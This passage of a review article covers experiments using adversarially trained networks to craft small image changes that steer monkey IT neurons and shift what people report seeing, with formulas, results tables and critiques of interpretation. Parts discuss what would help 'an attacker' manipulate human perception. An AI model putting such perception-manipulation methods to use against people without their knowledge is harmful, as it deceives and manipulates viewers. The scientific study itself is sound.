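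| Method | Viewing time needed to fit a model | Where the search runs | Cost of each new target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bashivan and colleagues | About 2.4 hours (640 pictures, about 40 times each) | Computer | A new computer search and a short test |
| Walker and colleagues | About 1.5 hours (5,000 pictures once, 100 pictures ten times) | Computer, overnight | A new computer search and a short test |
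| Ponce and colleagues | None | Live, just over 4 minutes per 1,000 images, plus pauses | The whole live search again |

A fitted model takes more work at first, but researchers can reuse it for any target that involves the same neurons. Its gradients also make it much easier to find a small perturbation of a given photograph. The evolutionary method avoids model errors, but testing each candidate image takes recording time.

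None of these experiments was designed to deceive the animals. The monkeys only had to keep their gaze steady, and the optimised images were obviously artificial.

### Aiming at the neural pattern of another category

*Adversarial images for the primate brain* (Yuan, Xiao and colleagues, 2020) connected the firing of neurons to the choices of monkeys and people. The researchers fitted a network to 22 face-selective neurons in one monkey's IT cortex, and its predictions correlated with the neurons' responses to new pictures at 0.70. They then altered 40 photographs of human faces to move the predicted activity of all 22 neurons towards the pattern that monkey faces produce. At the highest of ten alteration levels, pixel values changed by an average of about 10 out of 255 (a mean squared error of 100). An unaltered human face and an unaltered monkey face typically differed by about 84.

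The team trained a classifier on the neurons' responses to unaltered faces. From the neurons' responses, it labelled 32% of the most strongly altered human faces as monkey faces, compared with 2.6% of unaltered ones. The success rate was 0% for perturbations made against the same network without fitting it to neurons, and 3% for random noise. The altered faces had success rates of 35% and 38% on neurons in two other monkeys.

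Two more monkeys had learned to sort human and monkey faces on a touchscreen. They put the altered human faces in the monkey category 56% and 46% of the time, but misclassified only 5% to 6% of unaltered faces. People who saw each picture for a full second made the same mistake 24% of the time, against 3% for unaltered faces and 2% to 6% for the controls. This effect is much larger than the few percentage points that Elsayed's team had obtained with brief exposures, and it needed no time limit. But the human result comes from 40 people, with only four at each level of alteration, and the team had excluded 33 others who made more errors on unaltered faces.

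The revised study, renamed *Fooling the primate brain with minimal, targeted image manipulation*, gives a more mixed result. With larger changes, the best model-based method made people classify 64% of altered human faces as monkeys. Getting people to misclassify half of the faces took a mean squared error of about 750, which is a root-mean-square change of about 27 levels out of 255 per pixel. Changes of only about 1.4 levels were enough to fool ordinary networks. When the team tried to turn monkey faces into human ones, or noise into faces, blending in a picture of the target worked better on people than the neural model.

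Yuan and colleagues also found a likely reason for the model's limits. Its predictions were much worse for a category of picture they had left out when fitting it, even if all the pictures were unaltered. One monkey also adapted as it practised on altered faces, and new ones fooled it less often.

The study's main contribution is linking the responses of monkeys' neurons to people's choices. In the revised version, the images that shifted the neurons most towards the target category tended to be misclassified most often by people. The correlation across individual images was modest, but the researchers judged it to be as high as the disagreement among people allowed. An image designed from a few monkey neurons can therefore influence what people report, at least for faces and with clearly visible changes.

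### Sensitivity to much smaller changes

Guo, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust as corresponding biological neural representations*, studied image perturbations small enough that people might not notice them. The team, like many others, had thought IT neurons were unlikely to respond to such small changes. Earlier experiments had used large or random alterations.

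For a site with response $r_i$, they defined sensitivity as

$$\tilde s_i(\epsilon) = \frac{1}{\sigma_i}\,\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_2 < \epsilon} \big|r_i(x) - r_i(x+\delta)\big|\Big],$$

where $\sigma_i$ is how much the site's response normally varies from one unaltered picture to another. A value of 1 means that a perturbation of size $\epsilon$ can change the response by as much as this normal variation. Dividing by $\sigma_i$ allows a fair comparison between neurons, which fire in spikes per second, and network units, whose scale is arbitrary.

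They had to estimate the maximum using a guide model, which began as an adversarially trained ResNet-50 with random connections to 21 IT sites in one monkey. Each day they computed perturbations, showed the monkey the original and altered pictures for 100 milliseconds each, and retrained the model on the responses before the next session. There were six sessions of about five hours each, or 30 hours in total. Between the second and the last day, the effect of the smallest perturbations grew 2.7 times. Five hours of recording would therefore have made these neurons look much more robust than they are.

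Random variation in firing could have exaggerated the result, because the absolute difference between two noisy responses is never negative. To prevent this, the team counted a change as positive when it went in the direction the previous day's model predicted and as negative when it went the other way.

All 21 sites were sensitive, and the researchers could find an effective perturbation near most of the pictures they tested. The sites were about ten times less sensitive than units in an ordinary ResNet-50, as people had expected, but slightly more sensitive than units in two adversarially trained networks. The true gap between the sites and the adversarially trained networks may be larger, because the researchers had full access to the networks but only an approximate model of the neurons.

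The changes could also reverse a site's apparent preference. One site responded weakly to dogs, but an $\ell_2$ perturbation of 2.5 made it respond to a dog picture as strongly as to pictures from its preferred category. Across 17 sites, this took an average perturbation of 4.0, almost the same overall size as the largest change allowed in the crocodile test. With a perturbation of 10, the sites averaged 310 spikes per second, compared with 216 for their preferred categories.

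### From a changed firing rate to a changed percept

Guo and colleagues also tested whether people could notice the perturbations. Online participants saw two pictures for 100 milliseconds each and judged whether they were identical. The monkey's neurons responded to perturbations of size 1, but participants shown perturbations of that size were right only 51% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. Turning one black pixel white is a larger change, with an $\ell_2$ size of $\sqrt{3} \approx 1.73$.

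Even the images that drove a site hardest usually didn't look to the researchers like the category that site normally responds to most. A high firing rate at a "face" site is therefore weak evidence that the animal sees a face. The monkey also didn't report what it saw, so the experiment can't show whether its perception changed.

Recognition depends on many neurons, and their combined signal may be more stable than any one of them. Suppose a decision uses the average response of $N$ sites, and a perturbation of size $\epsilon$ can change any one site by at most $\epsilon g$. If each site is sensitive to a different, unrelated direction in the image, the most that one perturbation can change the average is

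$$\frac{\epsilon g}{\sqrt{N}}.$$

With 100 sites, that is a tenth of the change possible at a single site. How much protection this gives depends on whether the sites' responses to natural pictures rise and fall together. If they do, the average varies as much as a single site does, so the perturbation is ten times weaker relative to that variation. If the sites vary independently, the natural variation of the average also shrinks to a tenth, and the protection disappears. Measuring one site at a time cannot show which case is closer to the truth. This is one reason it matters that later work, such as *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations* (Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues, 2025), targeted whole patterns of activity.

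Guo and colleagues describe it as an apparent paradox that perception is stable when neurons are so sensitive. The brain may correct the neurons' errors by combining the responses of many neurons, or at a later stage. Or object recognition may seem more robust than it is because nobody has searched for its weaknesses with a good enough model. They propose testing the second possibility by running the same kind of repeated search on people's answers.

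Recordings from inferior temporal (IT) cortex made it more plausible that small changes to an image could make people misperceive it. IT activity supports object recognition, and tests with random perturbations had made IT neurons look far more stable than they are. The belief that human recognition withstands small perturbations rested largely on the same kind of test, or on images designed for ordinary networks, whose units are about ten times more sensitive than IT sites. Adversarially trained networks matched the brain's sensitivity much more closely, which made them better candidates for finding small changes that would make people misperceive an image.

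## Adversarially trained networks change what people report seeing, 2023

An adversarially trained network resists tiny perturbations, but a larger one in the right direction can still change its answer completely. Gaziv and colleagues saw that people might have the same weakness, given the sensitivity Guo's team had measured in IT cortex. If people are about as sensitive as these networks, perturbations found by searching the networks should also change what people see.

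Researchers had also noticed that perturbations made with adversarially trained networks look meaningful to people, while those made with ordinary networks rarely do. Gaziv's team set out to measure this in *Strong and Precise Modulation of Human Percepts via Robustified ANNs*, the final version of which includes a supplement of control experiments.

### Nine animals and a fifth of a second

The guide models were four versions of ResNet-50. One was ordinary, and the other three were trained on perturbed photographs, with $\ell_2$ limits of 1, 3 and 10 on the perturbations. The pixel changes in the images people saw had separate limits, from 0.1 to 50.

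The photographs showed nine kinds of animal: dogs, cats, frogs, turtles, birds, primates, fish, crabs and insects. For each photograph and budget, the search produced one disruption image, which only had to stop the network from giving the correct answer, and eight targeted images, one for each of the other animals. For comparison, the researchers blended photographs with randomly chosen pictures of the target animal, staying within the same budget.

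Nobody retouched the images by hand. The search used no human responses, so the team could have made every image before recruiting any participants.

The 119 participants worked online through Amazon Mechanical Turk after passing a screening task. On each trial, the participant pressed a button in the middle of the screen and a picture appeared there for 200 milliseconds, with no mask before or after it. The screen then went blank for 200 milliseconds before nine labelled buttons appeared in a ring, in a new random order each time. The participant chose the label that best described the picture, with no time limit. A session had 100 main trials, 10 warm-up trials and 10 trials with unaltered photographs.

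The remaining 10 trials in each session showed a blue circle or triangle, which an attentive person should always name correctly. The team used mistakes on these to estimate how often each participant lapsed, meaning that they answered at random without regard to the picture. If an attentive participant would choose an answer with probability $p$ but lapses on a fraction $\gamma$ of trials, the measured rate is

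$$p' = (1-\gamma)\,p + \frac{\gamma}{9}.$$

Solving for $p$ gives the corrected rate,

$$p = \frac{p' - \gamma/9}{1-\gamma}.$$

Correcting for lapses made little difference, because the median lapse rate was 0% and the mean was 4.9%. At the mean rate, a true probability of 60% would produce a measured rate of about 58%.

### What people reported

| Picture shown, with a budget of up to 30 | Reports |
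|---|---|
| Unaltered photograph | 11.6% left the original category |
| Random noise | 13.4% left it |
| Disruption image from the ordinary network | Little change from unaltered photographs |
| Disruption image from the network trained at 3 | About 90% left it |
| Targeted image from the ordinary network | No shift towards the target |
| Photograph blended with a picture of the target | No shift towards the target |
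| Targeted image from the network trained at 3 | About 60% named the target |

Someone pressing buttons at random would choose the target 11% of the time, but people looking at a clear photograph of a dog rarely call it a frog. People misidentified 11.6% of the unaltered photographs. If those errors were spread evenly over the eight wrong animals, each would receive about 1.5% of the answers, so a rate of 60% is a very large change.

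The difference between 90% and 60% makes sense because the disruption search could move each photograph towards whichever wrong category was easiest to reach, while the targeted search had to reach one particular category, however unlike the original it was. Gaziv and colleagues suggest that most photographs lie close to several other categories, but not necessarily to all of them. The title of the study's first version called the short routes to these nearby categories "wormholes".

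Perturbations from the network adversarially trained at 1 disrupted people's answers less than those from the network trained at 3. Training at 10 gave no further benefit and made the perturbations less effective for their size. People chose the target more than 10% of the time once the budget reached about 9 for the network trained at 3, about 11 for the one trained at 10, and about 47 for blending.

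The team also compared people with the surrogate networks, which were not used in the search. With ordinary networks, even very small perturbations fooled the surrogate but had almost no effect on people. Adversarial training removed most of this difference, but perturbations typically still had to be about twice as large to change people's answers as often as the surrogate's. An attacker who judged an image by its effect on a second network would therefore overestimate its effect on people.

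Viewing time had surprisingly little effect on the disruption rate. The researchers retested some of the disruption images, at a budget of 20, for durations from 17 to 800 milliseconds. The rate was largely unchanged between 100 and 800 milliseconds, and the shortest exposures raised it modestly, if at all. Elsayed's team, by contrast, had relied on showing images briefly. Brief viewing is therefore unlikely to explain the main result, although the retest did not cover the largest budget or unlimited viewing.

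### Other starting pictures and other targets

The team tested whether a guide model works only on photographs like those in its training set by repeating the targeted search, at a budget of 30, with three other kinds of starting picture. People chose the target 51% of the time when the starting pictures showed the same animals but came from another source, 55% when they were arbitrary photographs, including some from social media, and 70% when they were random coloured noise.

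The noise result is less impressive than it looks, because a picture of noise contains no animal to compete with the new one and the participant has to choose one of the nine. The researchers also say the results often looked unconvincing for some target animals.

They also tried animals that weren't among the nine categories, such as koalas, owls and zebras. Instead of training a new classifier, they averaged the network's internal activity over 60 pictures of each animal. If $\phi(x)$ is the activity for an image $x$ and $\bar\phi_t$ is the average for the target, the search looked for

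$$\delta^* = \underset{\|\delta\|_2 \le 30}{\arg\min}\; \big\|\phi(x+\delta) - \bar\phi_t\big\|_2^2.$$

People still tended to choose the intended animal, though less often than in the main experiment. So an attacker can target a new category with a few dozen example pictures and no retraining.

In another test, the researchers targeted two animals at once, such as a frog and a bird or a primate and a fish. Complete success would have split people's answers equally between the two. The results fell short of this, but the search often merged features of both animals in one picture instead of placing them side by side. Targeting three animals was much harder within a budget of 30.

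### Whether anyone misperceived anything

These results show that a search on a network can control what people report. It is harder to say whether the people were wrong. A sceptic can argue that the perturbation visibly adds real features of the target, such as a beak or a frog's eyes, to the photograph, so people who answer "bird" or "frog" are correctly reporting what the picture now shows.

Gaziv's perturbations were very probably visible. *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes* (2025) reports a pilot experiment in which a budget of 5 was too small for people to notice the noise. Gaziv's main results used a budget of 30. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) tested detection with an $\ell_\infty$ budget, and people identified more than 80% of altered images when pixel values could change by up to 8 of 255 levels,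 or about 3% of the range. At Gaziv's budget, the root-mean-square change was about 8%. Both studies used other perturbations, so neither gives a detection rate for Gaziv's images.

There is also direct evidence that these methods add new objects to a picture. In *L-WISE*, Talbot, Kreiman and colleagues (2024), including Gaziv and DiCarlo, used the same kind of search to make animals easier to recognise. They call the features that a perturbation introduces "hallucinations", meaning things that the network and the viewer both perceive but that were never in front of the camera. In one picture, something resembling a whole extra antelope appeared in the foreground. A viewer who points out that antelope is right about the picture and wrong only about the scene the camera recorded, like someone who trusts a retouched photograph.

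Gaziv and colleagues have two main pieces of evidence that the effect isn't trivial. One is the size of the change, which is too small for the search to have simply replaced one photograph with another. The other is the failure of blending. Moving from a photograph $x$ towards a picture $x'$ of the target produces

$$x + t\,(x' - x), \qquad t = \frac{30}{\|x'-x\|_2} \approx \frac{30}{130} \approx 0.23.$$

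When a picture is about 77% dog and 23% frog, people still call it a dog. The network's perturbation is no larger than the change made by mixing in that much frog, but most people call the result a frog. The network must therefore have captured something about which changes matter to people.

Blending is a weak comparison, though, because it uses much of the budget on the background of the target photograph and puts the frog wherever it appears in that photograph. A more demanding comparison would give the same budget to a skilled illustrator, or to a program that copies only the frog's outline and eyes. If either did as well as the network, the experiment would mainly show that the search is an efficient way to draw. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) describes an image editor that let the researchers change pictures by hand within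 a fixed limit. Other people often gave the edited pictures a new label, so a small distance between two images doesn't guarantee that they show the same thing.

The effect's stability over time makes it more useful to an attacker, but also harder to call a misperception. Gaziv's participants rejected the original category about as often after 800 milliseconds as after 200, which suggests that many would give the same answer however long they looked. Elsayed's team treated the answer people gave with unlimited time as correct, and by that rule those answers would not be mistakes.

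Research on the robustness of classifiers has run into the same problem. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* estimates that about 10% of attacked CIFAR-10 images no longer fit their original label, even though no pixel value changed by more than 8 on the 0–255 scale. It calls these images invalid and attributes them to the attack, but it also presents examples of them as evidence that human vision is brittle. The data fit either description. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) leans towards the first, suggesting that some successful attacks of this size have altered the features that people and networks use.

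Gaziv's team set out to test the assumption that no perturbation within a budget of 30 can change what people call a picture. That assumption is false, whether the new answers are errors or accurate descriptions of an altered image. The evidence that people misperceive the images is much weaker, because nobody can check these answers by measurement.

The result also falls well short of Wichmann and Geirhos's strict test, although the viewing conditions are close to what they asked for. Their limit corresponds to an $\ell_2$ size of at most 3.9, but the best guide network needed a budget of about 9 to get even 10% of answers to match the target. At the strict limit, images made with these networks would probably lead almost nobody to mistake bananas for a crocodile. Even at a budget of 30, about 40% of targeted trials failed. But Gaziv and colleagues emphasise that their figures are lower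 bounds on human sensitivity, because a better model of human vision might find smaller perturbations that work.

### What nine buttons and pooled answers hide

Participants had to choose one animal even if they saw a strange mixture, because there was no button for "none of these" or "a dog with something odd about its face". A person who pressed "frog" for a picture designed to look like both a frog and a bird may well have noticed the bird too.

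Nine options are still better than two, because they make a lucky guess less likely and allow more kinds of error. But Dujmović and colleagues had shown that agreement between people and networks can fall almost to chance when the other labels are more tempting. Gaziv's nine categories are mostly easy to tell apart, and a list with several amphibians might have given a lower rate for "frog". Asking people to describe each picture in their own words would have shown whether they saw an ordinary frog, a damaged photograph of a dog or something in between.

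The rate of 60% is also an average over pictures and people, and the analysis required answers from only two different people for each picture. Very different situations could produce the same average. Perhaps 60% of the pictures work on everybody and the rest on nobody. Two viewers of the same picture would then always agree about whether it shows the target. Or perhaps every picture works on any given viewer with a probability of 60%, independently of the others. Two viewers would then disagree in

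$$2 \times 0.6 \times 0.4 = 48\%$$

of cases. An attacker would much prefer the first situation, because one test on one person would identify a picture that works on everyone.

Each picture received too few answers to estimate its success rate precisely. But Gaziv and colleagues have published the images and the participants' anonymised answers, so others can check how often pairs of viewers agreed across the whole set. They say it is still an open question which effects are common to everyone and which are specific to individuals.

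The same perturbation may affect people differently. *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs* (2025) uses networks to make images on the boundary between two categories, on the hypothesis that different people will see them differently. A perturbation that moves a photograph just across the boundary for an average viewer could leave many others still seeing the original category.

### Making pictures easier to recognise

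Talbot and colleagues reversed the aim of the search. Instead of pushing a photograph away from its correct category, they strengthened the evidence for that category. They used the network's logit for the correct answer, which is the raw score that the network later converts into a probability. If $L_{\text{true}}$ is this score and $L_c$ is the score for a competing category $c$, the search looked for

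$$\delta^* = \underset{\|\delta\|_2 \le \epsilon}{\arg\max}\;\Big[L_{\text{true}}(x+\delta) - \alpha\,\overline{L_c(x+\delta)}\Big],$$

where the bar means an average over the competing categories. With $\alpha = 0$ the search only raises the correct score, and with $\alpha = 1$ it also lowers the others.

In the first experiment, 62 online participants sorted photographs into 16 kinds of animal after seeing each for 17 milliseconds. They classified 75% of the unaltered photographs correctly. Accuracy on the altered photographs rose with the pixel budget and reached 84% at a budget of 20, where the gains appeared to be levelling off. The improvement was larger for photographs that the network had rated difficult. Three standard methods for improving contrast and lighting, including the automatic setting in Adobe Lightroom, had no significant effect, although they changed the pictures by more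 than a budget of 20 allows. Perturbations from an ordinary network had a negligible effect.

The unaltered network score also predicted which photographs people would get wrong. When a correct trial is paired with an incorrect one, the photograph from the correct trial has the higher score 72% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The score predicted errors better than earlier measures of image difficulty, but it still leaves a lot of uncertainty about any single picture.

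Talbot's team then used both abilities to teach people unfamiliar categories. Participants learned to distinguish four species of moth, four kinds of skin lesion, or two kinds of growth in colon tissue. They saw 128 training pictures and learned the right answer after each one. They then took a test on 40 new, unaltered pictures without feedback.

The L-WISE group started training with the pictures that the network rated as easiest, and the training gradually added harder ones. The enhancement budget started at 8, halved after each block of 16 pictures, and dropped to zero for the last two blocks. The control group saw randomly chosen, unaltered pictures throughout.

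| Task | Control group, test accuracy | L-WISE group, test accuracy | Gain in the margin above chance | Reduction in training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four moth species | 47% | 60% | 58% | 20% |
| Four skin lesions | 38% | 47% | 72% | 23% |
| Two colon growths | About 64% | 68% | 33% | 22% |

The gains of 33% to 72% are in how far accuracy exceeded chance, which is 25% with four options and 50% with two. Accuracy itself improved by about 4 to 13 percentage points. Both groups saw the same number of pictures, so the shorter training time came from participants answering faster.

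The team also tested the two methods separately on moths and skin lesions:

| Training pictures | Moths, test accuracy | Skin lesions, test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Random and unaltered | 47% | 38% |
| Enhanced, with the enhancement fading | 58% | 45% |
| Enhanced, in shuffled order | 53% | 39% |
| Easier pictures first | 49% | 44% |
| The same selection method, in shuffled order | 58% | 45% |
| Both methods (L-WISE) | 60% | 47% |

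Enhancement worked better when it faded over time than when strongly and weakly enhanced pictures came in a random order. Choosing easier pictures helped even when they appeared in random order. Using both methods gave the highest accuracy, but not significantly higher than fading enhancement or shuffled easy pictures alone.

These tests avoid the main problem in interpreting Gaziv's results, because the final pictures were unaltered and had a known correct answer. People who trained on enhanced pictures recognised real moths better, so the perturbations must have drawn attention to features that real moths have. In one species, for example, the search enlarged the dark spot in the middle of each wing.

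Larger perturbations may teach the wrong features. In an early pilot with skin lesions, the enhancement began at a perturbation budget of 20 and decreased steadily. The enhanced group's accuracy dropped suddenly when the enhancement ended, and the group did not do significantly better than the control group on the test. Talbot and colleagues suspect that participants had learned exaggerated features and couldn't find them in unaltered pictures. At high budgets, the search also turned benign moles into similar smooth blobs, which hid much of the variety a doctor would encounter.

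## Small image changes that steer chosen neurons in monkeys, 2025 and 2026

Gaziv's team did not record brain activity when participants pressed "frog" for an altered photograph of a dog. In 2025 Gaziv and colleagues studied the neural effects of such alterations in monkeys. They wanted to make small changes to ordinary photographs that would shift the activity of chosen neurons in IT cortex by chosen amounts without disturbing nearby neurons. Guo's team had already used small image perturbations to change the activity of single IT sites, but controlling several sites together is harder, as Bashivan's team had found in V4. Implanted electrodes and pulses of light can also drive neurons, but they require surgery, and Gaziv's team describes their precision as crude.

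### Two days per experiment

On the first day, a monkey looked steadily at a dot while at least 10,000 ImageNet photographs appeared twice each, for 100 milliseconds at a time. At the published pace, this takes about two hours of steady viewing. Each monkey had two or three 96-electrode grids in IT cortex, but the team used only the sites that responded consistently to repeated pictures, usually about ten.

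Overnight, the researchers fitted a model to those sites. They took a ResNet-50 adversarially trained with an $\ell_2$ limit of 2 and learned weights that map one of its late layers to the recorded activity. On held-out photographs, average scores were between 0.65 and 0.79, where 1 is the noise ceiling. The researchers then used the model to compute perturbations for new photographs, typically taking 5,000 gradient steps for each one.

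On the second day, the monkey saw the original and altered photographs in random order, each about 40 times, while the team recorded from the same sites. The results come from six such experiments in three monkeys and cover about 60 different goals.

### Movement along the target and off it

The activity of $n$ sites can be treated as a point in a space with $n$ axes, one for each site. A perturbation moves the point away from where the unaltered photograph had put it. If $r(x)$ is the list of responses to photograph $x$, and $\hat u$ is a list of length 1 that gives the intended direction, the team's two measures are

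$$\Delta = r(x+\delta) - r(x), \qquad \mathrm{DM} = \Delta\cdot\hat u, \qquad \mathrm{DOM} = \frac{\big\|\Delta - (\Delta\cdot\hat u)\,\hat u\big\|_2}{\sqrt{n-1}}.$$

Direction modulation (DM) measures how far the point moved in the intended direction, and direction orthogonal modulation (DOM) measures how far it moved in all other directions.

Suppose there are only two neurons, A and B, and the goal is to excite A without affecting B, so that $\hat u = (1, 0)$. A perturbation that raises A by 3 units and B by 0.5 has a DM of 3 and a DOM of 0.5. If the goal were to raise both equally, the same perturbation would have a DM of about 2.5 and a DOM of about 1.8. The DOM is higher in this case because A rose much more than B.

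One unit, written σ, is the standard deviation of a site's responses to about 50 unaltered photographs. A site's natural responses span roughly 4σ from weakest to strongest. The team also rescaled the response space so that responses to natural photographs vary equally in every direction, which removes the correlations between sites.

The search raised the predicted DM as far as it could while keeping the predicted DOM under a limit of 0.1 to 0.5 units. Unlike the attacks described so far, it has no pixel budget in its published formula, which instead limits the side effects on neurons. When that limit was set to zero, the search found no perturbation that worked.

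### How far the neurons moved

In the simplest experiment, the team recorded seven sites and tried to excite three of them, one at a time, using 50 photographs.

| Target site | Responses to unaltered photographs (spikes per second) | Average response to altered photographs | Average increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54 to 294 | 514 | 5.4σ |
| 2 | 78 to 223 | 252 | 3.8σ |
| 3 | 27 to 164 | 152 | 3.5σ |

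Each electrode picks up several neurons, so the rate of 514 spikes a second is their combined firing. At the first two sites, the altered photographs produced more activity on average than any of the 50 originals did. At the third, their average was just below the highest response to an original. Activity at the other six sites usually changed little.

Four further experiments used goals that involved several sites at once, with ten directions in a space of ten sites. The typical DM was 2.7σ, and the ratio of DM to DOM averaged 2.6 to 1 across the experiments. A change in a random direction would give about 1 to 1, so the method clearly steered the activity in the intended direction. But the formula for DOM divides by $\sqrt{n-1}$, which is 3 for ten sites. Without that division, the total movement off the target direction is about $3/2.6 \approx 1.15$ times the movement along it, though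 it is spread over nine directions.

The side effects also differed from one photograph to the next, so averaging over several images partly cancelled them and raised the ratio to 4.9 to 1. The higher figure matters if the brain areas that receive signals from IT cortex add them up over one or two seconds, which the experiments didn't test.

Some directions were much easier to reach than others, partly because activity at some sites naturally rises and falls together. Pushing those sites apart requires patterns of activity that photographs rarely produce. The model predicted average movements of about 4σ to 10σ depending on the direction, and it mostly ranked the directions correctly. In three of the four experiments, the team chose the eight directions that the model rated easiest and the two it rated hardest, out of 637 candidates, so the typical figure of 2.7σ is weighted towards easier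 directions.

The model also predicted larger intended effects and smaller side effects than the team measured. To see how much of this came from the fitting step alone, the researchers replaced the monkey's neurons with units from their own network. Even when they fitted the connection with as many images as ImageNet contains, the ratio of intended effect to side effects was five times lower than predicted. An imperfect fit can therefore make predictions for optimised images too optimistic even when the underlying network is exactly right.

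The last experiment imitated normal viewing, in which a person's eyes move around a scene. The team photographed 12 scenes with a smartphone and cut eight pieces from each. Each piece appeared for 180 milliseconds, with 20 milliseconds between pieces. The target was the logo of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, drawn as a grid in which each cell stood for the change in one site's activity. Producing the whole logo at once would have taken 91 sites. The team instead used six sites and split the logo into 11 columns, each with its own set of altered images.

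The recorded changes spelled a recognisable "MIT". Each of the logo's 11 columns is an average over 96 image pieces shown 25 times each. The researchers placed the columns side by side afterwards, so the monkey's brain never held the whole logo at one time. The typical DM was 2.9σ, close to the 3.2σ they measured for comparison under ordinary laboratory conditions.

### A new perturbation for every image

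A single perturbation that could be added to everything a viewer sees, like a tint on glasses, would be much more convenient than a new one for each image. Gaziv's team tested this on one of their fitted models. They searched for perturbations of 50 photographs together and penalised differences from the average perturbation. As they increased the penalty, the perturbations became more alike and the predicted effect on the target shrank to nothing. They didn't try a fixed perturbation on a monkey, so this is a prediction, though the model usually erred by overestimating the effect.

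The reason is that the same pixel change affects a neuron differently in different pictures. For a small perturbation, the response is approximately

$$r(x+\delta) \approx r(x) + g(x)\cdot\delta,$$

where $g(x)$ is the gradient of the response for photograph $x$. One $\delta$ can work for every photograph only if their gradients point in similar directions. Suppose that $K$ photographs have gradients of equal length at right angles to one another. The best shared perturbation then has only $1/\sqrt{K}$ of the effect of one computed for a single photograph. For 50 photographs this is about 14%, and for a million it is 0.1%. Darkening the fur around a dog's mouth might suggest a beak, while darkening the same pixels in a street scene would do nothing of the kind.

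A perturbation also has to fit the image that reaches the eye, which changes whenever the viewer looks somewhere else. The simulation of normal viewing avoided this problem because the researchers chose the pieces in advance and the monkey held its gaze still. If the viewer looked around freely, a computer would have to finish its search within about 200 milliseconds, the length of a typical fixation. Even at one millisecond per step, the 5,000-step search would take five seconds, or about 25 fixations. A shorter search might be good enough, but Gaziv and colleagues say that strong effects in natural viewing depend on receiving the expected image early enough to compute the change.

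The team also applied seven standard Photoshop effects to the photographs. The model predicted that these would move activity only slightly towards the targets and generally cause larger side effects. It also predicted that lowering a site's activity would work less well than raising it, perhaps partly because a site that already responds weakly to a photograph has little activity to lose. The experiments therefore concentrated on raising activity.

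### Strong effects on neurons and an unknown effect on vision

The team describes the perturbations as nearly imperceptible based on looking at the images. They didn't test whether people or monkeys could tell an altered photograph from the original. The monkeys earned water for keeping their gaze steady and never reported what they saw.

The researchers suggest that many different states of IT cortex may correspond to nearly the same percept. If so, an image could push neurons well beyond their usual range without the viewer noticing anything, and this kind of control would be a poor way to make people misperceive. Alternatively, the percept may have changed, but the experiment could not detect it.

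With so few sites, it is hard to rule out either reading. Macaque IT cortex contains roughly 10 million neurons, and its activity probably varies along at least 1,000 independent dimensions. Gaziv's team measured side effects only at the recorded sites, so thousands of other neurons could have changed along with the target. The team limits its claims to small groups of sites and lists larger groups and tests of perception as future work.

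*Model-Guided Microstimulation Steers Primate Visual Behavior* (2025) used a model to help decide how to electrically stimulate high-level visual cortex in two macaques doing a recognition task, and the stimulation produced significant perceptual changes. Unlike this stimulation, changing an image requires no surgery, but nobody has yet shown that the nearly invisible image changes in Gaziv's monkey experiments have a comparable effect on perception.

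The team itself is interested in treatment. IT cortex sends signals to areas such as the amygdala, which may be involved in mood and anxiety. The lecture abstract *Do contemporary, machine-executable models of primate sensory systems unlock the ability* (World Wide, 2025) raises the possibility of future clinical benefit. For treatment, it would be an advantage if patients saw nothing unusual.

### Models that predict equally well but behave differently

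Gaziv's team used one kind of guide model throughout, so their results can't show whether its adversarial training mattered. In *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes*, McNeal and Ratan Murty approached this question by attacking models of the human brain. They fitted 14 standard networks and several adversarially trained versions of ResNet-50 to brain-scanner recordings from four people. The recordings covered three regions that respond most strongly to faces, bodies and places, respectively. They fitted the models on 485 photographs and tested them on another 515.

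The standard networks predicted the recordings about equally well. The researchers then searched for perturbations that would change the predicted response as much as possible within an $\ell_2$ budget of 5, which allows a root-mean-square change of about 1.3% per value. Predictions from models built on standard networks changed drastically, often beyond any realistic response, while shuffled noise of the same size had little effect. Predictions from the adversarially trained models were much more stable.

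Perturbations made against one standard model barely affected the others. This is a serious problem for using such models to influence a brain. If two models predict the same recordings equally well but are affected by completely different perturbations, at most one of them can correctly predict which perturbations affect the brain.

McNeal and Ratan Murty then let the perturbations grow until each model's prediction had changed by the same fixed amount. The adversarially trained models needed larger perturbations, but these transferred much better to other models and made sense to a viewer. Perturbations targeting the face region made the picture more or less face-like, and those meant to raise the predicted response of the place region turned people into parts of the background. Size explains some of the difference between the models, since a standard model reaches the same predicted change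 with a perturbation too small to show anything recognisable. But random noise of equal size transferred less well, so size doesn't explain all of it.

The study argues for adversarial training on the assumption that a good brain model shouldn't react to changes people can't see. That assumption is doubtful, because Guo's team found that IT sites in monkeys responded to perturbations that people could hardly detect. A scanner's measurement of a brain region averages over many neurons and may be steadier than a recording from a single site, but McNeal and Ratan Murty collected no new recordings and say that the effect of such perturbations on the scanned regions is unknown. Adversarial training may also have a drawback, since *Small-scale adversarial perturbations expose differences between predictive encoding models* reports that it made encoding models more robust but worse at predicting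 brain activity.

### Testing the models on real neurons

In *Parametric control along the encoding axes of IT neurons uncovers hidden differences*, Prince, Wang and colleagues at Harvard (2025) recorded from face-selective parts of IT cortex in two macaques. They directly compared two models fitted to the responses to 800 photographs, one based on an ordinary ResNet-50 and the other on an adversarially trained version. At many sites, the two models predicted responses to new photographs almost equally well.

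The group then chose ten starting photographs and the five most reliable sites in each monkey. For each combination of site, model and photograph, they made a series of 11 images that the model predicted would move the response in even steps from below its starting level to above it. The monkeys saw the images the next day. If the model is accurate, the neuron's firing rate should rise steadily through the series.

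With the adversarially trained model, the correlation between the intended and measured responses averaged 0.86 in the first monkey and 0.71 in the second. With the ordinary model, it averaged 0.47 and 0.31. Correlation measures whether firing rose and fell as intended, not whether it changed by the predicted amount, so a model could reach 0.86 and still greatly overestimate the size of the changes. The images suggest that the ordinary model did worse because it tended to alter textures such as hair and fur, whereas the adversarially trained model strengthened the contours of faces.

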